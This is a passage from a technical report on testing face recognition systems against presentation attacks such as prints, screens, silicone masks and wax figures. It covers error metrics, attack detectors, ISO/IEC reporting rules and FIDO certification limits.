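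Apila also tried the thresholds on 2,175 morphs, pictures that blend two people's faces so that both might match. At the 0.1% target, the FLUXSyn-ID threshold accepted 73.4% of the morphs as a match even for the person they resembled less, while the Syn-Multi-PIE threshold accepted 13.6%. Both settings are labelled "FMR 0.1%", so a report that gives only the nominal FMR omits this difference in security. For the person the morph resembled more, the table gives 56.0% accepted at the FLUXSyn-ID threshold of 0.630 but 83.4% at the higher threshold of 0.640. One of the published figures must be wrong, because raising a threshold can't let more morphs through.

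Morphs are a different threat from the photos and masks in the attack scenario, and Apila tested only one network, but the practical advice is still sound. Apila recommends using synthetic faces to set an initial threshold, then checking it on real data from the intended use, adding a safety margin at low FMRs and testing separately against attacks.

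## Published results on accuracy and vulnerability

For more than a decade, researchers have tested face recognition systems without an attack detector in both the licit and attack scenarios. These systems accept between 0% and almost 100% of attacks, depending on the attack, the threshold and the system.

### Four systems on Replay-Attack

In 2014 Chingovska and colleagues tested four methods on the 20 people in Replay-Attack's test group. All four methods used features that engineers had designed by hand, as was usual before neural networks took over:

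- GMM describes a face by the statistics of many small patches.
- ISV extends GMM by estimating how pictures of one person vary between sessions, so that it can discount that variation.
- LGBPHS compares histograms of local texture.
- GJet compares filter responses at points on a grid laid over the face.

Chingovska and colleagues set each threshold at the equal error rate of the licit scores in the development set, then measured all errors on the test set. The half total error rate (HTER) is the average of the false acceptance rate (FAR) and the false rejection rate (FRR).

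| System | FAR | FRR | HTER | IAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISV | 0.00% | 0.17% | 0.08% | 92.6% |
| GMM | 0.05% | 0.24% | 0.14% | 91.5% |
| GJet | 0.28% | 0.24% | 0.26% | 95.0% |
| LGBPHS | 1.47% | 2.13% | 1.8% | 88.5% |

All four systems told the 20 people apart almost perfectly and accepted about nine in ten attacks. Their IAPARs range from 88.5% to 95.0%, but the differences mean little because each person is the target of 5% of the attacks, and the whole range is only slightly wider than that.

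At these thresholds, GJet appears to be the most vulnerable system. The ranking changed when Chingovska and colleagues used their weighted framework to let attacks influence the threshold. ISV had the lowest combined error only when attacks were given very little weight. At higher weights, GJet had the lowest combined error and accepted the fewest attacks.

This can happen because IAPAR measures how many attack scores are above the threshold, not how far above it they are. For example, two hypothetical systems could both have a licit threshold of 0.5 and genuine scores of 0.7 or higher. In the first, every attack scores between 0.6 and 0.7, so the system accepts them all, but a threshold of 0.7 would stop nearly all of them without rejecting any genuine users. In the second, a tenth of the attacks score below 0.5 and the rest are scattered among the genuine scores. Its IAPAR is lower, at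 90%, but no threshold can reduce it much without rejecting genuine users. GJet's attack scores were presumably more like those of the first system. The collection had 20 people, so GJet's advantage might not carry over to another one, but the example shows why ranking systems by IAPAR at the licit threshold can mislead an operator who is free to choose a stricter threshold.

### Where attack scores fall

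Chingovska and colleagues name four positions that attack scores can take relative to the other two classes. The last two columns follow from the definitions:

| Position | Attack scores lie | At a licit threshold | If the operator raises the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | Among the impostor scores or below them | Attacks do no better than strangers | Little changes, since few attacks succeed anyway |
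| Sub-optimal | Between impostors and genuine users | Success depends on where in the gap the threshold lies | Attacks fail before many genuine users do |
| Optimal | Among the genuine scores | Attacks succeed about as often as genuine users | Attacks and genuine users fail together |
| Super-optimal | Mostly above the genuine scores | Attacks succeed at least as often as genuine users | Genuine users fail first |

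An attack's position depends on the system, so the same print can be sub-optimal for one system and optimal for another. The Replay-Attack videos ranged from sub-optimal to optimal for the four 2014 systems. Chingovska and colleagues thought sub-optimal attacks were probably the most common, because even a realistic copy has flaws that lower its score. They expected the two higher positions to require a cooperative target, expensive materials or considerable skill. Attacks using ordinary prints and tablets have since reached the optimal position, although the volunteers in those tests had supplied good pictures of themselves.

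### Neural networks against photos and screens

Mohammadi and colleagues tested three neural networks (VGG-Face, LightCNN and FaceNet), ISV, and a commercial product from Rank One Computing. They used MOBIO, a collection of phone videos, for the licit scenario only, and Replay-Attack, MSU-MFSD and Replay-Mobile for both scenarios. MSU-MFSD lacks enrolment data, so they enrolled people from laptop videos and took the genuine probes from phone videos. This change of camera may have raised the FRR.

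*Spoofing Deep Face Recognition with Custom Silicone Masks* (Bhattacharjee, Mohammadi and Marcel, 2018), a later paper from the same group, reprints the networks' results on the combined data. It again uses equal error rate thresholds from a development set.

| Network | FMR | FNMR | HTER | IAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| LightCNN | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 99.8% |
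| VGG-Face | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 97.0% |

The paper gives a 95% interval of 96.4% to 97.6% for VGG-Face's IAPAR. An interval that narrow would require about 3,200 independent attacks. The test groups of the three attack collections have about that many attack samples, but they come from only 47 people, so the samples are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, the networks clearly had almost no resistance to these attacks.

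*Real Masks and Spoof Faces* reports a similar test from 2021, with prints and tablet replays of another 47 people. The test used the threshold that gave an FMR of 1% on the same people's licit scores.

| Network | Genuine users accepted | Attacks accepted (IAPAR) | RIAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 100% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| VGG-Face | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| SphereFace | 75.9% | 66.3% | 90.5% |

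SphereFace seems much safer than the other systems, but it also rejected a quarter of genuine users' attempts. Its RIAPAR is only modestly lower than theirs, so most of its apparent resistance to attacks comes from rejecting more attempts of every kind.

The study was mainly about medical masks worn during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the researchers also recalculated the threshold using licit probes of people wearing them. They kept the same references and attacks, both showing bare faces. This change alone raised SphereFace's IAPAR from 66.3% to 84.2%. At the new threshold, SphereFace accepted only 20% of genuine users in medical masks. A picture of the account holder's bare face was therefore about four times as likely to be accepted as the account holder wearing a mask, which makes the attack super-optimal.

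### Wax figures

Jia, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Spoofing and Anti-Spoofing with Wax Figure Faces*, collected 2,300 pairs of faces from the web, each consisting of a celebrity and a wax figure of that celebrity. In 1,300 pairs both faces come from a single scene, typically the unveiling of the figure. The other 1,000 pairs combine separate photos. Jia and colleagues tested three systems at the thresholds recommended for them:

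| System | Recommended threshold | IAPAR, separate photos | IAPAR, same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace | Distance of 0.99 | 93.2% | 96.9% |
| Face++ | Error rate of 0.001% | 91.8% | 96.2% |
| VeriLook | FAR of 0.1% | 76.1% | 88.0% |

The column for separate photos is the better guide to a real attack, because a login system compares a new picture with an older one. Faces from one scene share the same light and camera, and often the same pose and expression. Both columns may still overstate the danger, because nobody presented the figures to the camera of a working login system. The recognition networks may also have been trained on web photos of the same celebrities.

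VeriLook's rates were lower because it matched fewer faces in general. According to Jia and colleagues, it failed to match some of the poorer figures and unusual poses, but it also matched fewer pairs of real faces than the other two systems did. A stricter nominal threshold can't be the reason, since VeriLook's FAR of 0.1% is a hundred times looser than the error rate given for Face++. However, the makers calibrated these nominal rates themselves, and the true rates on celebrity photos may be very different.

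### Silicone masks

Silicone masks have given much lower rates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a special-effects company make masks of six people, at about $4,000 each. They enrolled the six from photos and videos, and used these people and eight others for the licit comparisons. They then recorded 160 attack videos, some with a person wearing the mask and some with the mask on a stand. The networks were the same three that Mohammadi and colleagues had tested on photos and screens:

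| Network | FMR | FNMR | IAPAR | 95% interval for IAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% to 29.9% |
| LightCNN | 3.0% | 3.6% | 42.1% | 34.4% to 50.2% |
| VGG-Face | 4.2% | 3.6% | 57.9% | 49.8% to 65.6% |

FaceNet accepted the most photo and screen attacks but the fewest masks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that masks did worse than photos and screens because they were less realistic. Whether somebody wore the mask made no significant difference. Lighting may have mattered more. LightCNN accepted 48.7% of the attacks under ceiling lights and 27.5% when a lamp lit the mask from the left, but with about 40 videos per condition, the intervals for these two rates overlap.

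One reason for caution about the ranking of the networks is that the intervals were calculated as if every video were independent, although there were only six masks.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the threshold on the test data because they had too few people for a development set. FaceNet separated genuine users from impostors without error, so any threshold in the gap between their scores would have given the same perfect licit result. The mask scores lay largely in that gap, so FaceNet's IAPAR of 22.6% depends partly on where the software happened to place the threshold within it. A slightly lower threshold would have accepted more masks without changing the FMR or FNMR.

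*Custom Silicone Face Masks* (Raghavendra, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2019) tested two commercial products, VeriLook and FaceVACS, on a new mask dataset. According to a summary by Ibsen and colleagues, the highest IAPAR with masks of eight people was 28.2% at a FAR of 0.1%, and the systems stopped the attacks at a FAR of 0.01%. Sub-optimal attacks behave this way when an operator raises the threshold. The summary gives no FRR for the stricter setting, so it doesn't show how many more genuine users would have been rejected. Eight people are also too few to establish that such masks never work. If presentations of the same mask always gave the same result, eight failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence.

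### Printed T-shirts and projected faces

At the other extreme, Ibsen and colleagues reported in 2026 that T-shirts printed with faces had an IAPAR of about 99% against two recognition systems. This was an earlier test on the same database, which contains 1,608 recordings of 100 shirts. It assumes that the attacker has the reference image itself and that the software compares the face on the shirt and ignores the wearer's. Under those conditions, cloth evidently preserves nearly everything the two systems use to match faces. The test included no genuine samples of the printed faces, so it shows little about how accuracy relates to vulnerability.

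The optical attack that Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested in 2026 is much weaker, because the target's face appears only as a reflection over somebody else's. Counting only matches with the target, the share of frames accepted was:

| Network | IAPAR at an FMR of 5% | IAPAR at an FMR of 1% | FNMR at an FMR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 7.26% | 0.00% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 5.52% | 0.00% |
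| ArcFace | 6.73% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 2.84% | 3.70% |
| MagFace | 0.47% | 0.00% | 14.81% |

At the looser threshold, MagFace resisted the attack best, rejecting more than 99% of attacks, but it also rejected the most genuine samples, at 15%. This resembles the SphereFace result, but the gap between the two rates shows that MagFace's resistance did not come only from rejecting more samples overall. Fitzsimmons and Czajka credit MagFace's training method, which helps it cope with changes in image quality by making the vector for a face shorter when the picture is poor.

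The FNMRs are unreliable. The two nonzero values equal 1/27 and 4/27, so they may be based on as few as 27 genuine comparisons. ArcFace's drop from 6.73% to zero again shows how much the success of a sub-optimal attack depends on the threshold.

### Does greater accuracy bring greater vulnerability?

Ibsen and colleagues conclude from published tests with prints and replays that more accurate systems tend to accept more attacks. The TABULA RASA project reached the same conclusion. The usual explanation is that such systems give little weight to traces of paper or a screen, as they do to ordinary differences between pictures of the same person.

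ISV makes this discounting explicit. As Mohammadi and colleagues describe it, the method represents picture j of person i as

μᵢⱼ = m + U xᵢⱼ + D zᵢ

Here m is a general model of faces, U xᵢⱼ is the effect of the session (light, pose, expression) and D zᵢ is the part specific to the person. The stored reference is m + D zᵢ, without the session term. If the dull colours of a print resemble a change of lighting, the method is likely to remove much of their effect too, leaving the target's face.

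The 2014 experiment tests this idea fairly cleanly, because ISV is essentially GMM with the session term added. Adding it lowered the HTER from 0.14% to 0.08% and raised the IAPAR from 91.5% to 92.6%. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but with 20 people they are too small to be much evidence.

Other comparisons seem to support more strongly the claim that more accurate systems are more vulnerable to spoofing. LGBPHS was the least accurate system in 2014 and accepted the fewest attacks. On the photo and screen collections, FaceNet had a lower HTER than VGG-Face but a higher IAPAR. SphereFace was far less accurate than ArcFace and accepted a third fewer attacks.

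False rejections of genuine users explain part of this pattern, however. A faithful copy scores about as high as the person it copies, so a system that rejects a quarter of genuine attempts will probably also reject at least a quarter of good photos. Ibsen and colleagues note this problem with the main exception in their survey, an ISV system that accepted fewer print and replay attacks than the rest but had a high FNMR. Including a weak system can therefore create a correlation between accuracy and vulnerability even if no system scores paper or screens lower than real faces.

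That exception also shows that a method's accuracy can change from one test to another, since ISV had been the most accurate of the four systems in 2014. The ranking of the neural networks changes too. LightCNN scored 99.33% and FaceNet 99.2% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, but FaceNet's HTER was a quarter of LightCNN's on the combined attack collections. A study that takes accuracy figures from one collection and IAPARs from another may rank the systems wrongly.

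Accuracy can also raise the IAPAR through the choice of threshold. An accurate system has a wide gap between impostor and genuine scores. A threshold set by a target FAR lies at the bottom of this gap, just above the impostor scores, and the system accepts every attack that scores higher. This kind of vulnerability is easier to reduce than discounting, because an operator can raise the threshold within the gap while rejecting few additional genuine users. Discounting puts attacks among the genuine scores, where no threshold can separate the two.

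The silicone masks are the clearest evidence against the claim that more accurate systems are more vulnerable. On the same six masks, IAPAR was lowest for FaceNet, the most accurate network, higher for LightCNN, and highest for VGG-Face, the least accurate. One possible reason is that an accurate system both ignores differences between pictures of one person and detects small differences between people. A photo of the target shows the target's own features, so only the first ability affects whether the system accepts it. A mask may get the shape of the nose or jaw slightly wrong, and a more accurate network may then treat it as a different person's face. If so, greater accuracy would make a system more likely to accept faithful copies and less likely to accept poor ones.

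This would explain why FaceNet accepted more photos and screens than VGG-Face but fewer masks. The explanation is still a guess, because there were only six masks and FaceNet's threshold is in doubt. Three systems would also fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

On balance, the published results support the claim that a system that recognises people well will accept nearly every good photo or screen image of them unless something else stops the attack, and that improving its accuracy further gives no protection. The broader claim usually made, that improving accuracy increases vulnerability, is hard to test with prints and screens because success rates of 98% or 99% can hardly rise. Attacks with middling success rates would be more informative. A good test would present them to a few dozen systems, on the same people and at the same measured FAR, and report each system's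 FRR alongside its IAPAR.

### Comparisons across papers

It is tempting to line up acceptance rates from different papers, but the papers usually differ in more than the thing a reader wants to compare:

| Tempting comparison | Rates | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face and commercial products, on silicone masks | 57.9% and at most 28.2% | FMR of 4.2% against FAR of 0.1%; different mask datasets |
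| VeriLook on wax figures and on silicone masks | 81.8% and at most 28.2% | Web photos against recordings of masks; possibly different versions of the product |
| ArcFace on prints and screens, and on projected faces | 98.4% and 0% | Complete face against a blend of two; impostor scores from the same people against scores from other collections |
| Systems of 2014 and neural networks, on photos and screens | 88.5–95.0% and 97.0–99.9% | One collection of low-resolution video against three, two of them sharper |
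| T-shirts and silicone masks | About 99% and 22.6–57.9% | Exact reference image against a handmade likeness |

The difference in thresholds is enough to make the comparison of VGG-Face with the commercial products invalid. VGG-Face accepted more than forty times as many zero-effort impostors as the commercial products did, and a stricter threshold would also have rejected some of the masks. The two papers don't show which system would have done better at the same FAR.

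VeriLook had a nominal FAR of 0.1% in the wax test, and the silicone result also applies at 0.1%, but this doesn't solve the problem because the real FARs on the two groups of people may have been quite different. The ArcFace figures, which share an FMR of 1%, have the same weakness. The difference between them is so large that the attacks themselves are probably the main cause, but the size of their effect is unknown.

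The units differ as well. The projection study counts video frames, the silicone study counts whole videos, and the wax study counts single pictures.

The comparison over time matters most for the claim about accuracy because it seems to show vulnerability rising as recognition improved. But the neural networks were tested on newer collections of attacks, made with sharper cameras and screens, so part of the rise may come from better attacks. Comparing old and new methods within a single study avoids this problem, and Mohammadi and colleagues make this possible by including ISV, the older method. However, their ISV may not be the same system as the one tested in 2014, even on Replay-Attack, because they trained its general face model on MOBIO rather than on Replay-Attack's own training group.

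## Testing a system that includes an attack detector

At its original threshold, the system in the invented example accepts 92% of screen videos. An attack detector can stop most of them, but it will also mistake some live faces for attacks. Adding a detector therefore changes the results of both the licit and attack scenarios, so the tester has to rerun both.

### Joining the detector to the comparison step

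The detector and the comparison step look for different things, so each makes a mistake that the other has to correct. Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel (2013), in *Anti-spoofing in action*, set out what each part tends to do with the three kinds of input:

| Presentation | Comparison step | Attack detector | Whole system should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | Accepts | Accepts | Accept |
| Zero-effort impostor | Rejects | Accepts | Reject |
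| Presentation attack | Accepts | Rejects | Reject |

The simplest way to combine the detector and the comparison step is in series, so that the system accepts a person only if both do. If the detector comes first, the comparison step doesn't process the attacks that the detector stops. However, according to *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances*, the two delays add up, so an average attempt takes longer.

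In a parallel design, both parts work on the picture at the same time, and software combines their scores into one. Chingovska and colleagues tried three combining rules. Write v for the comparison score and d for the detector's score, which is higher the more lifelike the presentation seems:

- The sum rule uses v + d.
- Logistic regression uses 1 / (1 + e^−(av + bd)), with the weights a and b fitted to training examples.
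- Polynomial logistic regression adds the terms vd, v² and d², so the boundary between accepted and rejected presentations can be curved.

With the sum rule, a stranger's live face (low v, high d) and a good photo of the target (high v, low d) may both score close to a genuine user. Fitted weights reduce this problem but don't remove it.

When the detector and the recognizer run in series, the detector can only add rejections, so the FAR in the licit scenario can't rise. Combining their scores can raise the FAR, because a stranger's live face increases the combined score. The combined score also has a new scale, so the tester has to set a new threshold on the development set.

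### The detector's own errors

The detector has two error rates. APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks of one species that the detector classifies as bona fide. BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of bona fide presentations, including those by zero-effort impostors, that it classifies as attacks. Both rates depend on the detector's threshold, and testers often report one at a fixed value of the other. For example, BPCER20 is the BPCER at the threshold where APCER is 5%, or 1 in 20.

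Suppose the invented laboratory adds a detector in series. It misses 10 of the 200 screen videos and rejects 4 of the 160 genuine probes, so the APCER is 5% for this species and the BPCER is 2.5%. Printed photos would need their own APCER. Four errors are too few for a reliable BPCER. ISO/IEC advises testers to make more bona fide presentations than the rule of 30 requires, which means more than 1,200 at a 2.5% error rate.

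The choice of people and conditions matters as much as the number. ISO/IEC warns that a detector may make most of its bona fide errors on people who barely follow the manufacturer's instructions but whom the system can still recognise. A tester who leaves these people out will report a BPCER that is too low.

### Three levels of evaluation

How much a tester can measure depends on which part of the product is under test. ISO/IEC distinguishes three levels and requires the report to state which one applies:

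| Level | What the tester can observe | Main error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Attack detector (PAD subsystem) | The detector's decision or score for each presentation | APCER, BPCER |
| Data capture subsystem | Whether the device captured a usable sample | Share of attacks captured; failures to acquire or enrol live people |
| Full system | Whether the system accepted the claim | IAPAR, FAR, FRR, RIAPAR |

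At the capture level, a tester often can't tell why an attack failed. If a camera takes no picture of a mask, the detector may have recognised the mask or the image may have failed a quality check. No comparison takes place at this level, so the results don't show whether a captured attack would have matched anyone.

A full-system test covers the face comparison as well as the attack detector. Some products let the tester see the detector's decisions, while others return only a final yes or no. ISO/IEC allows either kind of test, but the tester can tell which part stopped an attack only when the detector's decisions are visible.

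### From detector errors to system errors

A detector's APCER is not the system's vulnerability, because an attack that gets past the detector still has to match the target. If the two parts err independently, the rates for a system in series are:

IAPAR with detector = APCER × IAPAR without detector

FRR with detector = BPCER + (1 − BPCER) × FRR without detector

FAR with detector = (1 − BPCER) × FAR without detector

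Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *t-EER*, derive these formulas for voice systems and say that they apply to any biometric trait. For the invented screen videos, the IAPAR becomes 0.05 × 0.92 = 4.6%, or about 9 of the 200. The full breakdown is then:

| Invented screen videos | Match the target | Don't match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses the attack | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Detector stops the attack | 175 | 15 | 190 |
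| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

Only the 9 attacks in the first cell succeed. In the licit scenario, the comparison step rejects 3 genuine probes and the detector rejects 4. If the errors are independent, these are almost certainly different probes, so the system now rejects 7 of the 160 genuine probes, an FRR of 4.4%. The FAR hardly changes.

The detector offers a much better trade-off than raising the threshold. In the invented example, the stricter threshold still accepted 60% of screen videos and rejected 10% of genuine probes. With 1,000 genuine attempts for every screen attack, it would reject about 250 more genuine attempts for each additional attack it stopped, compared with about 29 for the detector.

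A lower APCER doesn't guarantee a safer system, though. Suppose two other detectors are tested on the same 200 videos. The first misses 10, all of which match their targets, so its APCER and the system's IAPAR are both 5%. The second misses 18, an APCER of 9%, but 14 of these are too blurred to match anyone, so only 4 succeed and the IAPAR is 2%. Kinnunen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the detector that did best on its own did not always protect the whole system best.

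### When the errors are not independent

Kinnunen and colleagues defend the independence assumption by arguing that the detector and the comparison step perform different tasks. The assumption is also convenient because separate teams can build the two parts without anyone having to run both on the same recordings. *Fingerprint recognition with embedded presentation attacks detection* (2021) describes a simulator that likewise predicts the performance of a series system from the separate error curves of its two parts.

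The argument from different tasks is weak because both parts work from the same picture. A sharper print or screen preserves more of the target's face and shows fewer signs of being a copy, so it may match better and look more real. Chingovska and colleagues (2014) similarly expect the attacks with the highest comparison scores to look more realistic and contain fewer flaws. If so, the attacks that the detector misses would be the most likely to match, and the true IAPAR would be higher than the formula predicts. Blur can have the opposite effect if it hides both the texture of the screen and the details of the face.

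The formula's possible error depends on how often the species matches. In the invented test, the detector misses only 10 screen videos, so no more than 10 can succeed, and the formula already predicts 9. But if only 20 of 200 silicone masks matched their targets and the detector missed 10 masks, the formula would predict one success, while the true number could be anything from 0 to 10. The assumption is therefore riskiest for attacks that seldom match, where a tester may be most inclined to trust a low predicted rate.

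Errors on genuine users can overlap as well. Someone standing in the dark may fail both the comparison and the liveness check. If all 3 probes that the comparison step rejected were among the 4 that the detector rejected, the FRR in the invented example would be 2.5% instead of 4.4%. A tester with access to both decisions can avoid the assumption by running every presentation through both parts and counting the errors.

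A system in series is also harder to summarize because it has two thresholds, and many pairs of thresholds make the FRR equal to the overall false accept rate. Kinnunen and colleagues propose using the pair at which FRR, FAR and IAPAR are all equal, and call that shared value the concurrent tandem equal error rate. It doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it is useful for comparing designs. An operator who cares more about one of the errors will want different thresholds.

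### What fusion did on Replay-Attack

In 2013 Chingovska and colleagues joined the GMM face recognition system to three detectors, one at a time, and tested the results on the Replay-Attack collection. One detector examined the texture of single frames, another examined how texture changed over time, and the third checked whether the face and the background moved together, as they do when somebody holds up a photo. The detector that followed texture over time did best overall:

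| Combining rule | HTER | IAPAR |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.14% | 91.5% |
| Series | 6.46% | 4.0% |
| Sum | 7.79% | 3.6% |
| Logistic regression | 2.75% | 9.0% |
| Polynomial logistic regression | 1.48% | 13.7% |

The rules that stopped the most attacks also reduced accuracy the most. The HTER, the average of FAR and FRR, understates the harm to genuine users. The FAR was only 0.05% without the detector, and adding the detector in series can't raise it, so an HTER of 6.46% implies that the series system rejected about 13% of genuine samples. Polynomial logistic regression rejected fewer genuine samples, with an FRR of 1.82%, but it raised the FAR from 0.05% to 1.14%, letting in more than twenty times as many strangers. Rerunning only the attack scenario would not reveal this increase.

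The comparison isn't entirely fair to the series design. Chingovska and colleagues set the series system's detector threshold at the detector's own equal error rate, which takes attacks into account, but they set the threshold for the combined scores using licit data alone. A more lenient detector threshold would have reduced the series system's FRR and raised its IAPAR, so part of the difference between the rules comes from the thresholds.

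In the 2014 paper, Chingovska and colleagues used polynomial logistic regression to combine all three detectors with each of four recognition systems. Without detectors, these systems accepted about nine in ten attacks. Adding the detectors reduced the IAPAR to 2.6% for GJet, 3.9% for GMM, 5.2% for ISV and 5.7% for LGBPHS, even though the thresholds still came from licit scores. GJet had been the most vulnerable of the four without detectors and LGBPHS the least, so the detectors reversed the order of these two. The test group had only 20 people, so the reversal could be chance, but it is a reason not to choose a recognition system by its IAPAR without a detector when one will be added later.

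Accuracy fell less than in most of the 2013 results. ISV's HTER rose about tenfold, from 0.08% to about 0.8%, but remained low. When Chingovska and colleagues also counted attacks, the combined error of the four protected systems never exceeded 4.1%, whatever weight they gave the attacks, while that of some unprotected systems reached 25%. The unprotected systems did better only when attacks had almost no weight.

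These figures probably overstate how well the detectors work. Chingovska and colleagues fitted the combining rule using attacks from the same collection as the test attacks, so the system had already learned from similar prints and screens. An attacker with a new kind of instrument might succeed far more often than 6% of the time.

### Commercial detectors in poor light

Detectors can also perform worse on live faces outside the laboratory. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test of this sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security. Remote identity validation lets people prove who they are online, typically by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. The test covered nine commercial detectors from different companies. All were passive, meaning they judge a picture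 without asking the person to blink or turn their head.

In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies with an iPhone 14, a Pixel 7 and a Galaxy S22. Everyone used an application that guided them and took the picture automatically in good light. About half also took selfies with help from staff, once in office lighting and once in near darkness (20 lux or less). The companies had set their detectors to a target BPCER of 1%. Howard and colleagues counted a failure to respond as an error, took each detector's worst result across the three phones, and compared it with a benchmark of 3%.

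| Capture conditions | Detectors below 3% on every phone | Average BPCER | Median BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff help | 7 of 9 (78%) | 4% | 0% |
| Automatic capture | 4 of 9 (44%) | 8% | 2% |
| Low light, staff help | 1 of 9 (11%) | 14% | 4% |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few detectors did very badly. One rejected no live faces in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of those captured on the iPhone and only 4% of those captured on the Galaxy. A test with one phone could have made it look either useless or nearly acceptable. Another detector rejected 44% of live faces on the Galaxy even in office light.

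Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separated the effect of the conditions from differences between detectors and phones. In this model, a detector with a BPCER of 1.4% in office light would have 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. Low light multiplied the odds of an error by about four. If it had the same effect on the invented detector, the BPCER would rise from 2.5% to about 9%, and the system's FRR to about 11%, not counting any extra false rejections by the face comparison in low light.

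The one detector that met the benchmark throughout had a worst result of 2%. With roughly 300 people in the low-light test, the true rate could be just over 4%, so even this pass is uncertain. The evidence for a general decline is much stronger, since eight of the nine detectors missed the benchmark in low light.

The study included no attacks and no comparisons with references, so it gives no APCER or IAPAR, and a detector that passed everything would have had a perfect score. The results still have an indirect bearing on security. Howard and colleagues point out that most users of such a service are genuine, so an operator who receives many complaints may loosen the detector for everyone. The detector would then miss more attacks in good light as well.

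### Running the system with the detector on and off

When a product allows it, testing with the detector both on and off shows what the detector contributes. As *t-DCF* explains, a system without a detector is equivalent to one whose detector passes everything, with a BPCER of 0% and an APCER of 100%. For the invented system, the two runs give:

| Invented test | Detector off | Detector on |
|---|---|---|
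| FRR | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| FAR | 0.096% | 0.094% |
| IAPAR, screen videos | 92% | 4.6% |
| RIAPAR, screen videos | 93.9% | 9.0% |

With the detector off, 92% of the videos matched, so the IAPAR of 4.6% isn't the result of poor copies. The 92% match rate also suggests that almost every screen video would get in if attackers found a way past the detector.

Testers should put the same presentations through both versions of the system where possible. This is easy with stored recordings. In a live test, presenters improve with practice and instruments wear out, so the version tested second may face stronger or weaker attacks. Partly for this reason, ISO/IEC requires the report to give the order of presentations. It also recommends reporting how long the system takes with the detector on and off.

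The two runs also let an operator work out whether the detector is worth using. *Fingerprint recognition with embedded presentation attacks detection* does this with a simulator, varying the expected share of attacks to find when the detector should be switched on. In the invented test, the detector raises the FRR by 2.5 percentage points and lowers the IAPAR by about 87. If false accepts and false rejects have equal weight, the detector is worth using once screen attacks make up about 3% of all attempts to misuse the system. The stricter threshold was worthwhile only above about 25%. A gym with no history of fraud might still reasonably leave the detector off.

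### Averaging the errors

Researchers often summarise a detector by its half total error rate, the average of APCER and BPCER, although ISO/IEC calls reporting any such aggregate "not conformant" with the standard. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) still compares its method with others on a common benchmark mainly by this average, and reports the lowest mean, 3.74%, against 4.02% for the runner-up. An average of 3.74% could mean that a detector misses 7% of attacks and rejects almost no users, or that it misses almost no attacks and rejects 7% of users. A lead of 0.28 points therefore doesn't show which method an operator should prefer.

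Yet for full systems ISO/IEC requires RIAPAR, the sum of IAPAR and FRR. This sum also gives a security error and a convenience error equal weight, and it loses the same information, because a given total could come mostly from rejected genuine users or mostly from accepted attacks.

The standard requires RIAPAR because a badly set threshold can produce an IAPAR of zero by rejecting a large share of genuine users. That is a good reason to report the FRR too, but it applies equally to detectors, since one that classes every presentation as an attack has an APCER of zero. The standard nevertheless forbids averaging APCER and BPCER, even in a report that also gives them separately, so the fact that RIAPAR accompanies the separate rates doesn't justify the different treatment. The standard's wording would also forbid an average that used the APCER of the worst species, which involves no pooling.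 The different treatment therefore isn't justified by the fact that IAPAR covers one species at a time while researchers often pool species before averaging.

The two rules don't strictly contradict each other, because they apply to different levels of evaluation, but the reasons for them are hard to reconcile. If the comparison step of a system in series accepts every genuine user and every attack that reaches it, the system's IAPAR equals the detector's APCER and its FRR equals the detector's BPCER. Its RIAPAR is then exactly twice the forbidden average of APCER and BPCER. Good recognition systems attacked with good photos come close to this. In the invented test, APCER and BPCER add up to 7.5%, and RIAPAR is 9.0%.

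ISO/IEC permits a better single figure for detectors, the BPCER at a fixed APCER. An operator can see from it how many genuine users the detector will turn away at a stated level of security. The FRR at a fixed IAPAR would show the same for a full system.

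## Pass marks in standards and certification schemes

With its attack detector on, the invented system has an FRR of 4.4%, a FAR of 0.094% and an IAPAR of 4.6% for screen videos. The ISO/IEC standards contain no pass marks for judging whether these rates are good enough. ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test for presentation attacks and what to report, and ISO/IEC 30107-4 adapts the method to mobile devices. A laboratory could follow both exactly and report an IAPAR of 90%, so a vendor that advertises a product as "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" has not said how well it performed.

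Pass marks come from certification schemes, regulators and the organisers of public trials. They differ in their limits and in whether the same system must meet both the licit and attack requirements at a single threshold.

### The FIDO Alliance's limits

The FIDO Alliance runs two programmes. One certifies the biometric part of log-in devices such as phones, at four "BioLevels". The other, which it added in April 2024, covers remote identity verification, where software compares a selfie with the face on an identity document. Version 4.1 of the requirements, from January 2025, sets these limits:

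| Level | People in licit test | FAR | FRR | IAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% per species |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% per species |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% per species |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% per species |
| Identity verification, level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% per species, 4% overall |
| Identity verification, level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 7% with a photographed document, 5% with an image transferred electronically | 7% per species, 4% overall |

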